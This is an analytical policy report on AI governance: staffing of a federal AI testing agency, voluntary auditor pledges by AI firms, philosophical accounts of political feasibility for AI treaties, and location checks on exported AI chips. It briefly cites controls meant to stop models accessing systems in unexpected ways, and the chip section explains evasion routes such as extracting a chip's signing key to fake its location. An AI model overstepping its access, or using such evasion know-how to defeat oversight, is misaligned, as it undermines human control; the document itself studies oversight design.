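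The Obernolte–Trahan draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI's testing. At that level, Khan expects a shortage of expert staff to limit CAISI more than a shortage of computing power, because running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. OpenAI suggests giving CAISI fast-track hiring powers like those the government used for its chip subsidy programme. Those powers would speed up recruitment but wouldn't close the pay gap with frontier companies. CAISI would also need to recruit people who have worked at those companies, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon staff could return to companies whose models they had tested.

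The government has secret information about cyberattacks and biological weapons that would improve the tests, and OpenAI gives this as a reason for the government to run them. But agencies outside the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, hold much of that information. Khan notes that CAISI's staff would need security clearances and that the other agencies would need channels for sharing the information with them. Neither arrangement exists yet in a usable form.

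Staffing would directly affect how much the law could do. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release, and if it missed the deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty. If five developers each released four models a year, and CAISI had two teams that each needed six weeks per model, the teams could evaluate about 17 of the 20 models. About three would come out without an evaluation, and if one team resigned, that would rise to about 11. Khan objects that the rule constrains developers least when the agency is most overloaded, and suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission. An extension would give CAISI more time to evaluate the model but would delay the developer, who isn't to blame for the staff shortage.

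Khan's greatest concern is that Congress could override California's working law before the federal replacement could function. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that address the same risks. Congress can do that with one vote, but CAISI's methods would take years to develop.

OpenAI partly anticipates this. It says that CAISI should take on duties gradually, and that mandatory evaluations should begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. It sets no such condition for the override, which is to come with the federal framework "in place". A framework could exist in law well before anyone could operate it. Congress could address Khan's objection by making the override conditional on CAISI being ready, provided the law also specified who decides whether it is.

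### Six auditors by 31 December

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced dates for carrying out a voluntary accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in September. The companies made the commitments at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which was itself new. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported the adoption of the task force's charter only in mid-October.

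Each company has pledged to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

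The hiring deadline is almost certainly feasible. Four weeks is enough for a large company to sign a contract, and some firms, including Schellman, already sell this kind of service. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about the accord, Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), sees a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer, since Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, but the question is fair.

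It is much less certain that six competent audits will follow. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have no agreed minimum to check against. The standards are also internal to each company, so six auditors could end up applying six different sets of rules. According to the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor can check from documents that a company has such controls, but finding out whether they work is harder because it requires people who can test how a model behaves.

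There seem to be too few people qualified to audit frontier AI. Khan writes that a pool of qualified third parties "does not meaningfully exist today". Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff a strong regime, such as one proposed in Massachusetts, and that training more may take longer than many expect. Under the Massachusetts proposal, auditors would see models before release, question the companies and make recommendations.

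The shortage of specialists is more serious for some versions of the proposal than for others. If an audit took ten specialists, six companies would need 60, which someone could probably find. Continuous oversight of every new model would take many more. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The specialists' skills would therefore also go out of date.

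Requiring auditors to be trusted shrinks the pool further. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded a good deal of AI safety work. Other candidates learned their skills at the companies they would audit. Under the accord, each company also hires its own auditor, which raises the independence problem that Guha and colleagues identified. Khan lists the standard remedies as rotating auditors and having someone other than the company select them. Both work better when there are many auditors to choose from.

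Khan proposes that the government do the assessments instead. Certified private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, as with FedRAMP, the federal programme for vetting cloud services. With only about five frontier developers, a government team could be quicker to set up and more independent. The point about volume is persuasive, but the team would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, probably at lower pay. It could still make better use of them, because one team could apply the same standard to all the developers and use what it learned at one company when it examined the next.

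## Political feasibility: whether governments and firms would adopt it

A treaty might require the United States and China to tell each other about every training run above an agreed size and to admit each other's inspectors to their data centres. Even if the detectors worked and both countries had enough trained inspectors, the treaty would fail if either government refused to sign it.

People who call such a treaty politically infeasible may be making any of these claims:

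- *A forecast.* The governments probably won't adopt the treaty, or won't keep to it.
- *A judgement of ability.* The governments couldn't bring the treaty about even if they tried.
- *A report of what is respectable to propose.* Anyone who calls for the treaty will look naive or extreme. Campaigners call the range of ideas that people can safely propose the Overton window.

Whether a government could do something, whether it is likely to, and whether a politician can propose it without looking extreme are separate questions. Southwood's *The feasibility issue* notes that Australia could invade Tuvalu, though it almost certainly won't. It also notes that the Australian government could not eradicate recreational drug use however hard it tried. A politician can still promise to eradicate it without looking extreme.

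Judging whether the necessary governments and firms would adopt a proposal and keep to it requires a forecast. Philosophers who write about "political feasibility" usually mean whether they could do so. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith (2013) says that the phrase is not meant to pick out distinctively political obstacles. A philosopher may therefore call a treaty feasible and a diplomat call it infeasible even if they agree about every fact.

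### Hard and soft constraints

The most influential philosophical account is Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* (2012). It treats feasibility as a relation between agents, the actions and outcomes they pursue, and the historical context, and it proposes two tests. A categorical test excludes anything that conflicts with a *hard constraint*, such as a law of logic or nature. A comparative test ranks the remaining options by how likely they are to succeed given *soft constraints*, which make an outcome less likely without ruling it out.

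Lawford-Smith's later paper adds that some hard constraints are temporary or apply only to one agent. The total budget or workforce available is a hard constraint on a building project this year, but may not be in ten years. Someone who speaks only English can't negotiate in Mandarin today but could learn. By the same reasoning, no government can use a chip meter for a treaty inspection next month if nobody has finished designing it.

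Soft constraints include economic systems, political institutions, culture, and other people's motives. The US Constitution, for example, requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. This rule makes treaties less likely, but senators can change their minds, voters can replace them, and presidents sometimes use other international agreements that don't need a two-thirds vote.

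Nearly every obstacle people call political is a soft constraint, so the categorical test excludes very few AI treaties. Lawford-Smith accepts this consequence and argues that degrees of feasibility are more useful in politics than a yes-or-no answer. An outcome with low feasibility may still be worth pursuing if it would be good enough.

### The conditional account

On the *conditional account*, an outcome is feasible for an agent if the agent would be reasonably likely to bring it about by trying. Brennan and Southwood proposed this account in 2007, and Lawford-Smith revised it to make feasibility a matter of degree. She defines the feasibility of an outcome O as P(O | A), the probability of O given A, where A is the best action open to the agent.

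Some invented figures show how far feasibility can differ from a forecast. Suppose that a US president who pushed for the treaty as hard as possible would have a 30% chance of winning the Senate's consent, and that China would then have a 40% chance of ratifying. The treaty's feasibility for the president is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. If the president has a 10% chance of trying, and there is no chance of a treaty otherwise, the forecast is 0.1 × 0.12, or 1.2%. Two people could disagree about whether the treaty is feasible because one has the 12% in mind and the other has the 1.2%.

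Lawford-Smith assumes that the agent in question tries, but not that anyone else does. Other people's motives are part of the situation the agent faces, so they count as soft constraints, but the agent's own motives don't. For example, letting people leave North Korea is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un, because he could easily do it. Taking in North Korean immigrants is not very feasible for Australia, because Kim would have to let them out.

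Requiring a lot of effort doesn't make an action less feasible either. An action can be exhausting and still very likely to work if the agent does it. Betting everything on black at a casino takes almost no effort, but the chance of doubling the money is slightly less than half. A leader who says a treaty would be "too hard" may mean that the negotiations would take up a whole term in office, which is a drawback but doesn't affect feasibility, or that they would probably collapse, which makes the treaty less feasible.

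The account also requires an agent, which may be an individual or an organized group. Lawford-Smith gives the example of a vineyard whose grapes are about to go bad. A fruit-pickers' union can pick them, but a crowd of strangers who can't coordinate can't, even if there are enough of them. Similarly, every country could take steps that would end global poverty if the others did the same, but Lawford-Smith doesn't call ending poverty feasible on that basis, because doing so would ignore the difficulty of acting together. The claim that humanity could agree to limit AI has the same problem, since it doesn't identify an agent who would be likely to bring about the agreement by trying.

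### Objections to the conditional account

Southwood, who helped to originate the conditional account, now sees serious difficulties with it, including one about people who are unable to try. Suppose the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish and sees someone drowning among harmless ones. He would succeed in a rescue if he tried, so the conditional account counts the rescue as feasible, but his phobia makes him unable to try. Many people think the account gets this case wrong. The objection is less troubling for treaties, because a government that dislikes a treaty is seldom unable to try to adopt it.

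Southwood also doubts that feasibility always depends on an agent. It seems that democracy could be feasible in Equatorial Guinea even if no person or organization there could establish it, since democratic institutions might evolve gradually. Restraint among AI firms might spread in a similar way, through insurers, customers and professional norms. If so, someone who looked only for a government able to impose restraint would underestimate its chances.

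In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, Wiens (2014) objects that the account ignores limits on what an agent can be motivated to do, which people often count as limits on feasibility in ordinary speech. Wiens quotes Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, who said it was "not feasible" for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases because that would hurt its growth. Wiens takes Ghosh to be treating the government's reluctance to give up growth as a constraint.

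Wiens proposes that an outcome is feasible only if people could reach it from their present stock of resources, which includes motivation as well as money, technology and institutions. They can convert some of these resources into others, as when a government uses its institutions to build public support for a treaty instead of using them for something else. On this view, a country can run short of political will but can also build it up. Southwood replies that the condition isn't sufficient for feasibility, because someone with enough money for tickets could win ten lotteries in a day, and nobody would call that feasible. Wiens, however, presents it only as a necessary condition.

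Wiens's best point for AI governance is that an agent with good motives may refuse to cooperate when the stakes are high and it lacks assurance that others will do their part. Wiens suggests that international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars for this reason. A government may likewise want limits on AI training but refuse to sign an agreement because it fears that its rival will cheat. Anyone who reports a refusal should also report the reason, because better inspections might win over a government that fears cheating but would do little to persuade one that expects to win the race.

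### "Cannot" and "will not"

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, argues that being unwilling to do something does not remove the duty to do it. Estlund grants that people are obliged to do only what they can do, but notes that they often fail to do things they could easily do. On this view, a government that is unwilling to sign a treaty may still have a duty to sign it.

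The difficult case is someone who can't muster the will. Estlund imagines Bill, who dumps household rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to bring himself to dispose of it properly. Bill has no phobia or illness. On Estlund's definition, a person can do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. Bill would succeed, so he can stop dumping and is still obliged to.

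Estlund then asks whether it would matter if everyone were like Bill. Suppose Nina and then Kim give the same excuse as Bill. The excuse wasn't valid for Bill, and it doesn't become valid when more people give it, even if everyone does.

A government may have the legal power to sign a treaty and the means to comply, but refuse because it wants to keep its lead in AI. Its refusal is not evidence that it can't sign. If nine governments refuse for this reason, each is still able to sign. But their refusals matter to a tenth government that is willing, because it can't make a treaty alone.

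Southwood's (2015) objection to Estlund in *The Relevance of Human Nature* helps to show when unwillingness should count as inability. Southwood asks us to suppose that Bill selfishly dumps his rubbish, and that nothing he could ever have done, including taking anti-dumping classes, would have changed him. It is then much less obvious that Bill does wrong. Southwood adds that real cases like this must be very rare, because selfish people can change even if they seldom do. Governments change more readily than people's characters, since an election or a crisis can replace their leaders or priorities. On either philosopher's view, then, a government's present unwillingness is a poor excuse for not acting.

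*Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice* (Wiens 2015) distinguishes people who have made an honest effort from people who haven't. Danny starts writing a book, finds it harder than expected and drops it within a week. Claudia starts several books over several years and works through many setbacks, but gives up in despair each time. Wiens concludes that Claudia can't write a book, although her prose is excellent, while Danny perhaps could. Estlund responded in *Reply to Wiens* (2015), and in a later paper again maintained that Bill is able to take out his garbage. But Wiens's distinction is useful even to people who agree with Estlund, because it suggests where to look for evidence. A government that has submitted similar treaties to its legislature three times and lost has better grounds for saying "we can't" than one that has never submitted any.

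Estlund's argument is about what justice requires, not which policies to propose. Estlund imagines an economy in which everyone works to earn as much as possible before tax, even though the state then shares out all income equally. Estlund thinks a theory of justice could require people to build that economy and comply with it, even if they never would. But Estlund says that a proposal for an actual country is worthless if it ignores how people will behave. Similarly, it may be fair to blame a government for refusing to sign an AI treaty, but a plan that depends on its signature is still a bad plan if the government won't sign.

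### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 story of Professor Procrastinate is about how to act when someone could do the right thing but won't. The professor is asked to write a review and is capable of writing it, but if the professor accepts, the review will never get written. Jackson and Pargetter ask whether the professor should accept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the story to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith, in which a graduate student asks a professor for comments on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reads the paper, the student gets a first-rate job. If the professor declines, the student finds a mediocre reader and gets a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but doesn't read it, the student gets no job.

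*Possibilists* think the professor should accept, because accepting is part of the best available course of action. *Actualists* think the professor should decline, because accepting would in fact lead to the worst result. Estlund takes no side but argues that it is consistent to say both that the professor ought to accept and write the review, and that the professor ought not to accept. The value of one thing can depend on having another. Steak with steak sauce is good, but it doesn't follow that the sauce is worth having without the steak.

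A government that would sign a treaty and then cheat is like the professor. Suppose the treaty is worth 10 if both sides keep it and 0 if only one does. A narrower agreement that both sides would certainly keep, such as a hotline for reporting accidents, is worth 5. If the government is sure to cheat, its partner should choose the hotline, even though the government could keep the full treaty and ought to. If the government has a probability *p* of keeping the full treaty, the treaty's expected value is 10*p*, which is higher than the hotline's only if *p* is above 50%. If the hotline were worth 2 instead of 5, the break-even probability would be 20%.

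A government that refuses even to sign harms its partners less, because they lose only the time and attention they spent on it. But its partners face a similar choice between pressing for the best agreement and settling for one it would accept.

Southwood points out that it matters who is asking whether something is feasible. A journal editor who expects the professor not to finish a review can reasonably send the paper to someone else. It is less reasonable for the professor to decline because finishing the review isn't feasible, even if the editor's prediction is correct.

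### Whose refusal counts

A refusal to adopt a treaty is an obstacle for everyone except whoever is refusing, so the same treaty can face different obstacles depending on who is considering it.

| Person | Can cite as an obstacle | Can't cite as an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| President | Opposition in the Senate, refusal by China | The president's own reluctance |
| Senator | Other senators' votes | The senator's own vote |
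| Chief executive of an AI firm | Rival firms' refusal to slow down | The firm's own refusal |
| Campaigner | All of these refusals | The campaigner's own reluctance to campaign |

Suppose all 100 senators will vote, so the treaty needs 67 votes. If 66 senators have promised to support it and one is undecided, that senator's vote will decide the outcome. The senator may say that the treaty is unwise, or that voters would punish a vote in favour, and either might be a good reason to vote against it. But the senator can't honestly say that the treaty is a good idea but the Senate makes it infeasible. That would be a fair claim if only 50 senators had promised their support.

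A campaigner has to take all these refusals into account. In the earlier example, the president had a 10% chance of trying and the treaty had a 1.2% chance overall. If a campaign raised the president's chance of trying to 15%, the treaty's chance would rise to only 1.8%, compared with 12% if the president did try. It might be sensible for the campaigner to work on something else, but that doesn't mean the president should.

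*Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* criticizes both Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's theory and Wiens's for describing feasibility constraints from a third person's point of view, when the purpose of considering them is to guide someone's action. The criticism applies well to policy advice. An adviser who knows that the president dislikes treaties may leave a treaty out of a list of options and mark it "politically infeasible" in the file. The label is accurate for other advisers, but if the president reads it, it makes the president's own reluctance look like an external constraint.

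When advisers call a policy politically infeasible, they can avoid confusion by naming the people they expect to refuse it. A president who opposes a policy already knows that, so a memo to the president should cover what other people would do, such as how the Senate would vote.

### How well anyone can forecast adoption

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes the result as licensing in practice.

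A forecaster who read the order and predicted that Congress would pass no licensing law that summer would have been right, but a further prediction that the government wouldn't stop a leading company from offering its models would have proved wrong almost at once. The two predictions are easy to confuse because "the administration won't accept licensing" could mean either.

The episode shows that relying too much on stated policy, or counting only votes in Congress, can mislead. A new law needs majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature, but a department can act on powers it already has. Still, an order that removed two models for less than three weeks is weak evidence that the government would adopt a permanent licensing system and keep to it. A single case also can't show how often forecasts of this kind fail.

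It can be hard to tell whether a forecast was right, even afterwards. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were withholding details of the voluntary framework. Someone who had predicted in June that the framework would be working by the autumn would have had trouble checking that prediction.

Forecasts of adoption are probably most reliable when the period is short and the decision-makers are known. Predicting whether a particular Senate will pass a bill this month mostly means counting votes. Over ten years, the senators, the technology and the public's fears could all change, and one serious accident could change them quickly. Anyone arguing from the self-interest of states, as Koonin does, also has to allow for governments changing their view of what their interests are. Lawford-Smith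 points out that we know abolishing slavery was feasible only because it happened, and that people beforehand had to guess.

Southwood describes several mistakes that people make when they judge feasibility. They call something infeasible because it is unlikely, or because they think it is wrong. Sometimes they replace the proposal with a more demanding one, for example by calling a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when they mean one without higher petrol prices. A person might similarly reject an AI treaty as infeasible after imagining one that gives perfect certainty and has no downsides for either side. Southwood also reports, from work with Matthew Lindauer, that people who resist calling a proposal with downsides feasible can stop resisting once someone states those downsides explicitly. This suggests that some people who call a proposal infeasible are objecting to its downsides.

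The historical record may also make forecasters too pessimistic about restraint. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected possible cases in which governments or inventors delayed or gave up a technology that looked promising. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. In the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

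Maas gives several reasons why people undercount the cases in which a state gave up a technology. People remember new weapons and failed treaties more readily than machines that nobody built. Some decisions to stop left no public record. When people do learn of such a decision, they often assume that the technology would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

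This effect could matter a great deal. Suppose historians know of 30 technologies that states raced to build and 10 that they abandoned. States would seem to abandon a quarter of such technologies, but if another 20 abandoned ones left no trace, the true share is half. Nobody knows the number of missing cases, however, and someone who sets out to collect examples of restraint will find more of them than a random sample would contain.

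Many of the cases also had little to do with caution. Some projects ended because of cost, bureaucratic rivalry or political instability, which may not recur. Maas adds that AI lacks several features that helped restraint in the past, such as a long and uncertain path to any benefit, a single institution in charge, and strong public aversion. AI companies already earn money from each new model, which makes stopping harder than it was for a weapon that existed only on paper. Maas's argument is therefore a reason to consider restraint modestly more likely, but not to expect it by default.

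### Claims that help make themselves true

A forecast of whether a proposal will be adopted can affect whether it is. Suppose 60 of 100 senators privately favour a treaty, but most will say so only after 20 others have. If only five speak up, nobody joins them. Observers count five supporters, call the treaty politically infeasible, and turn out to be right. If 20 had spoken up, the other 40 would have followed, with no change in anyone's private opinion.

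Wiens describes a more dangerous version of this problem, in which a dictator would fall if 2% of the population joined a sustained protest, but nobody knows the threshold is so low. Maggie, who is typical of the most committed 2%, repeatedly resolves to confide in her husband or a friend, but each time she is too afraid that they might be informants. Wiens uses the case to argue that people's motives can make a whole society unable to build a democracy. The case also shows that a lack of open support can be poor evidence of what people want.

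Leahy and Gabe, who want to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with broadly human-level abilities or better), think something similar has happened among people who work on AI safety. They report that too many of the researchers, investors, politicians and others they spoke to thought stopping this progress would be great but infeasible. These people believed that anyone who called for it would lose credibility, and that people would then ignore that person's feasible suggestions too. So they thought it better to advocate the feasible measures and be tactical about the rest.

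Leahy and Gabe say their work is harder because others who want a halt publicly endorse only milder measures. As a result, outsiders tell Leahy and Gabe that they hold a minority view. Each person who stays silent makes it harder for the next to speak. Leahy and Gabe call this silence lying, and they tell people who feel trapped by the Overton window, "YOU ARE the Overton window".

The mechanism is plausible, but their evidence for its size is thin. They rely on private conversations and don't say how many people they spoke to or what share favoured a halt. One commenter on the essay asks whether most staff at the organizations it names believe that all progress should stop. If most don't, they are silent because they disagree, and there is no hidden majority to reveal. An anonymous survey would be a better way to find out than accusing people of dishonesty.

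Public positions can change. Leahy and Gabe complained that Amodei had presented a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and in September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, though still not a pause. The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" that July also made it possible to count employees who wanted the means to slow AI development, although they did not ask for a halt.

The usual defence of silence is that advocates have limited credibility and should use it where it will do most good. One commenter on the essay compares an advocate who stays silent to someone who would prefer a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass, which is honest as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another argues that no social movement would have got far without compromise. A third replies that people with radical demands can help moderates by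 making their position look reasonable in comparison.

Whether an adviser should call publicly for a halt depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose the adviser has a 30% chance of winning a modest safety rule worth 10 units of benefit, and calling for a halt would cut that chance to 20%, an expected loss of 1 unit. If a halt would be worth 300 units and the adviser's support raised its probability by half a percentage point, the expected gain would be 1.5 units, which exceeds the loss. If the support raised it by only a fifth of a percentage point, the gain would be 0.6 units, and speaking out wouldn't be worthwhile. A well-known scientist whose support others would follow has more reason to speak out than a junior official whom the minister would stop inviting to meetings.

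Advocates can often avoid the choice by saying separately what they want and what they expect. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Leahy and Gabe had criticized for silence, did this in a statement that a commenter quotes beneath their essay. He wrote that a long, global and effectively enforced pause could reduce the risk significantly if the world were united behind it, but that such a pause seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He added that a pause in the West alone would have more ambiguous effects. If he had written only that a pause was infeasible, a politician reading the statement would not have learned that he saw real merit in a global one, and might have been discouraged from helping.

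## How the three answers depend on one another, shown on location checks for AI chips

US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still get some there through buyers in other countries. One proposed remedy is to make chips report roughly where they are, so that exporters and officials notice when some go missing. The technical, organizational and political feasibility of this proposal affect one another. For example, a design that is harder to cheat may be harder to sell to foreign buyers, and a government that badly wants the scheme can pay to finish the engineering.

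### How a chip can show roughly where it is

In the usual method, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

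If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be on the Chinese mainland or the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. A 20-millisecond reply would mean the chip could be in Hainan, but wouldn't show that it was, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays. A reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, might take much longer than the minimum of 3 milliseconds.

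Someone who has taken a chip to China can make its replies slower but not faster, and relaying them through Singapore only lengthens the journey. A faster medium such as radio would help them a little, since radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious inspector would therefore take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is within 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.

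The servers have to be closer to chips that are near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server in the city would need a reply within about a millisecond to show that a chip was in Vietnam. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That distance adds about a third of a millisecond to a round trip. This is usually accurate enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

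Response timing shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies extraction of the key as the main security problem. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, which would then respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

In the same paper, Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of ping-based tracking as high and estimate that it would take two to four years. They assume strong political will and adversaries with the resources of a state, so their rating is best read as a forecast about a secured design.

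Simpler versions already work. Dorsey (2026), in the Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia also has a working product, which would fall in the deployable tier of *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That tier reflects how mature a technology is, not how well it resists cheating.

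### Who would run the servers and follow up alerts

Somebody has to place the timing servers, keep a list of which chips belong where, and investigate when a chip responds incorrectly or not at all. Nvidia does part of this with its free Fleet Intelligence software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip most widely used for AI. It uses signal delays and other data from the servers to assess whether chips are at authorized sites.

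The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces US export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as so constrained that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible. Location checks would help BIS decide where to look, but they would also give it more to do, because a chip that doesn't respond might be on its way to China, or it might be broken, switched off or behind a firewall.

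In an invented example, exporters have 400,000 tracked chips abroad, and 0.5% stop reporting their location each month. That is 2,000 chips, or 250 servers with eight chips each. If each server is one case and an investigator can resolve ten cases a month, BIS needs 25 investigators. Software that halved the number of accidental reporting failures would roughly halve the number of investigators needed, so better engineering can make up for a small staff.

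Investigators also need access to data centres, and BIS can't send officials into one in Malaysia if the operator and the Malaysian government object. Nvidia can make access a condition of doing business. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that the company will add physical on-site checks to its software tracking. In Southeast Asia, cloud companies must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Losing that status would hurt a company that hopes to buy next year's chips, but not a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear.

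Nvidia is an awkward choice of investigator because it would be looking for wrongdoing among its own customers. It has appointed a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive and board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). An independent check would still be valuable, so BIS would need enough staff to audit Nvidia's work even if Nvidia ran every server.

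### Congress, Nvidia and China

Congress has moved towards requiring some form of location check. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill. The House bill would have made chipmakers include location technology before exporting their chips, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). By July 2026 the act was expected to join the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website.

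On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add them to the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, congressional leaders hadn't released the final text and the act wasn't law. It looked likely, but not certain, to pass. Nvidia, with White House backing, had lobbied to strip a different chip bill from the previous year's NDAA.

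Nvidia's position on smuggling has changed. In May 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence" of it (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes Nvidia's software as optional for customers, and Nvidia marketed it as a way to manage their fleets. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require the software at neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date, so in early December the requirement was a commitment and not yet evidence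 of a working regime.

Nvidia's view of a legal mandate is harder to establish. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and former particle physicist, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him of the same measures, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this from MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The two statements may also be compatible, since engineers can think a mechanism is buildable while a trade group doubts that every member could put it on every exported chip by a legal deadline.

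China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain backdoors, hidden features that would give the United States access. Nvidia denies it, The Decoder reports. How much China's objection matters depends on what the checks are for. A scheme to notice chips that leave Malaysia for China needs the cooperation of exporters, buyers and perhaps Malaysia, but not Beijing. Verifying a treaty between the United States and China would require Chinese officials to accept the devices in their own data centres, and the same suspicion could lead them to refuse.

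### Three versions of a location check

People use "location verification" for designs that differ in what they would ask of everyone involved.

| Version | Strength against smugglers | What it takes to run | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary software | Weak, because a smuggler won't install it | Timing servers and a help desk | Almost nobody |
| Mandatory hardened design | Stronger, because every exported chip has a protected key, but a chip that stops answering still works | Timing servers, a register of chips, and investigators | Chipmakers who bear the cost, and foreign buyers who suspect a backdoor |
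| Hardened design with remote disablement | Strongest, because a smuggled chip eventually stops working | Licence servers that almost never fail, and a quick way to correct mistakes | Buyers and governments that don't want their computers to depend on US permission |

Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds falls between the first two. The software is the same, but some customers can no longer decline it.

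If a location check only tracks chips, a smuggler can unplug one from the internet and keep using it. Disabling chips that stop reporting solves this problem. David Leppik describes the same choice for remote management tools in a comment on a blog post by Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. In a Chinese server farm that blocked outside connections, he writes, such a tool would have to either do nothing or disable the machine.

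Foster has favoured the stricter option since the beginning. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from booting. *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) proposed both time-limited licences and circuitry that proves a chip's location. An expiring licence can work even on a chip that never goes online again. With a 90-day licence, someone who steals a chip just after renewal gets 90 days' use from it. A 7-day licence cuts that to a week, but then a week-long fault in the licence server could shut down every honest customer's chips too.

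This is why the most robust version may be the least acceptable. Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to reassure critics about this. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the act forbids such mechanisms, but the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily. The clause makes the act easier to support, but it also means the act doesn't require the feature that would do most to stop a smuggler from using a stolen chip.

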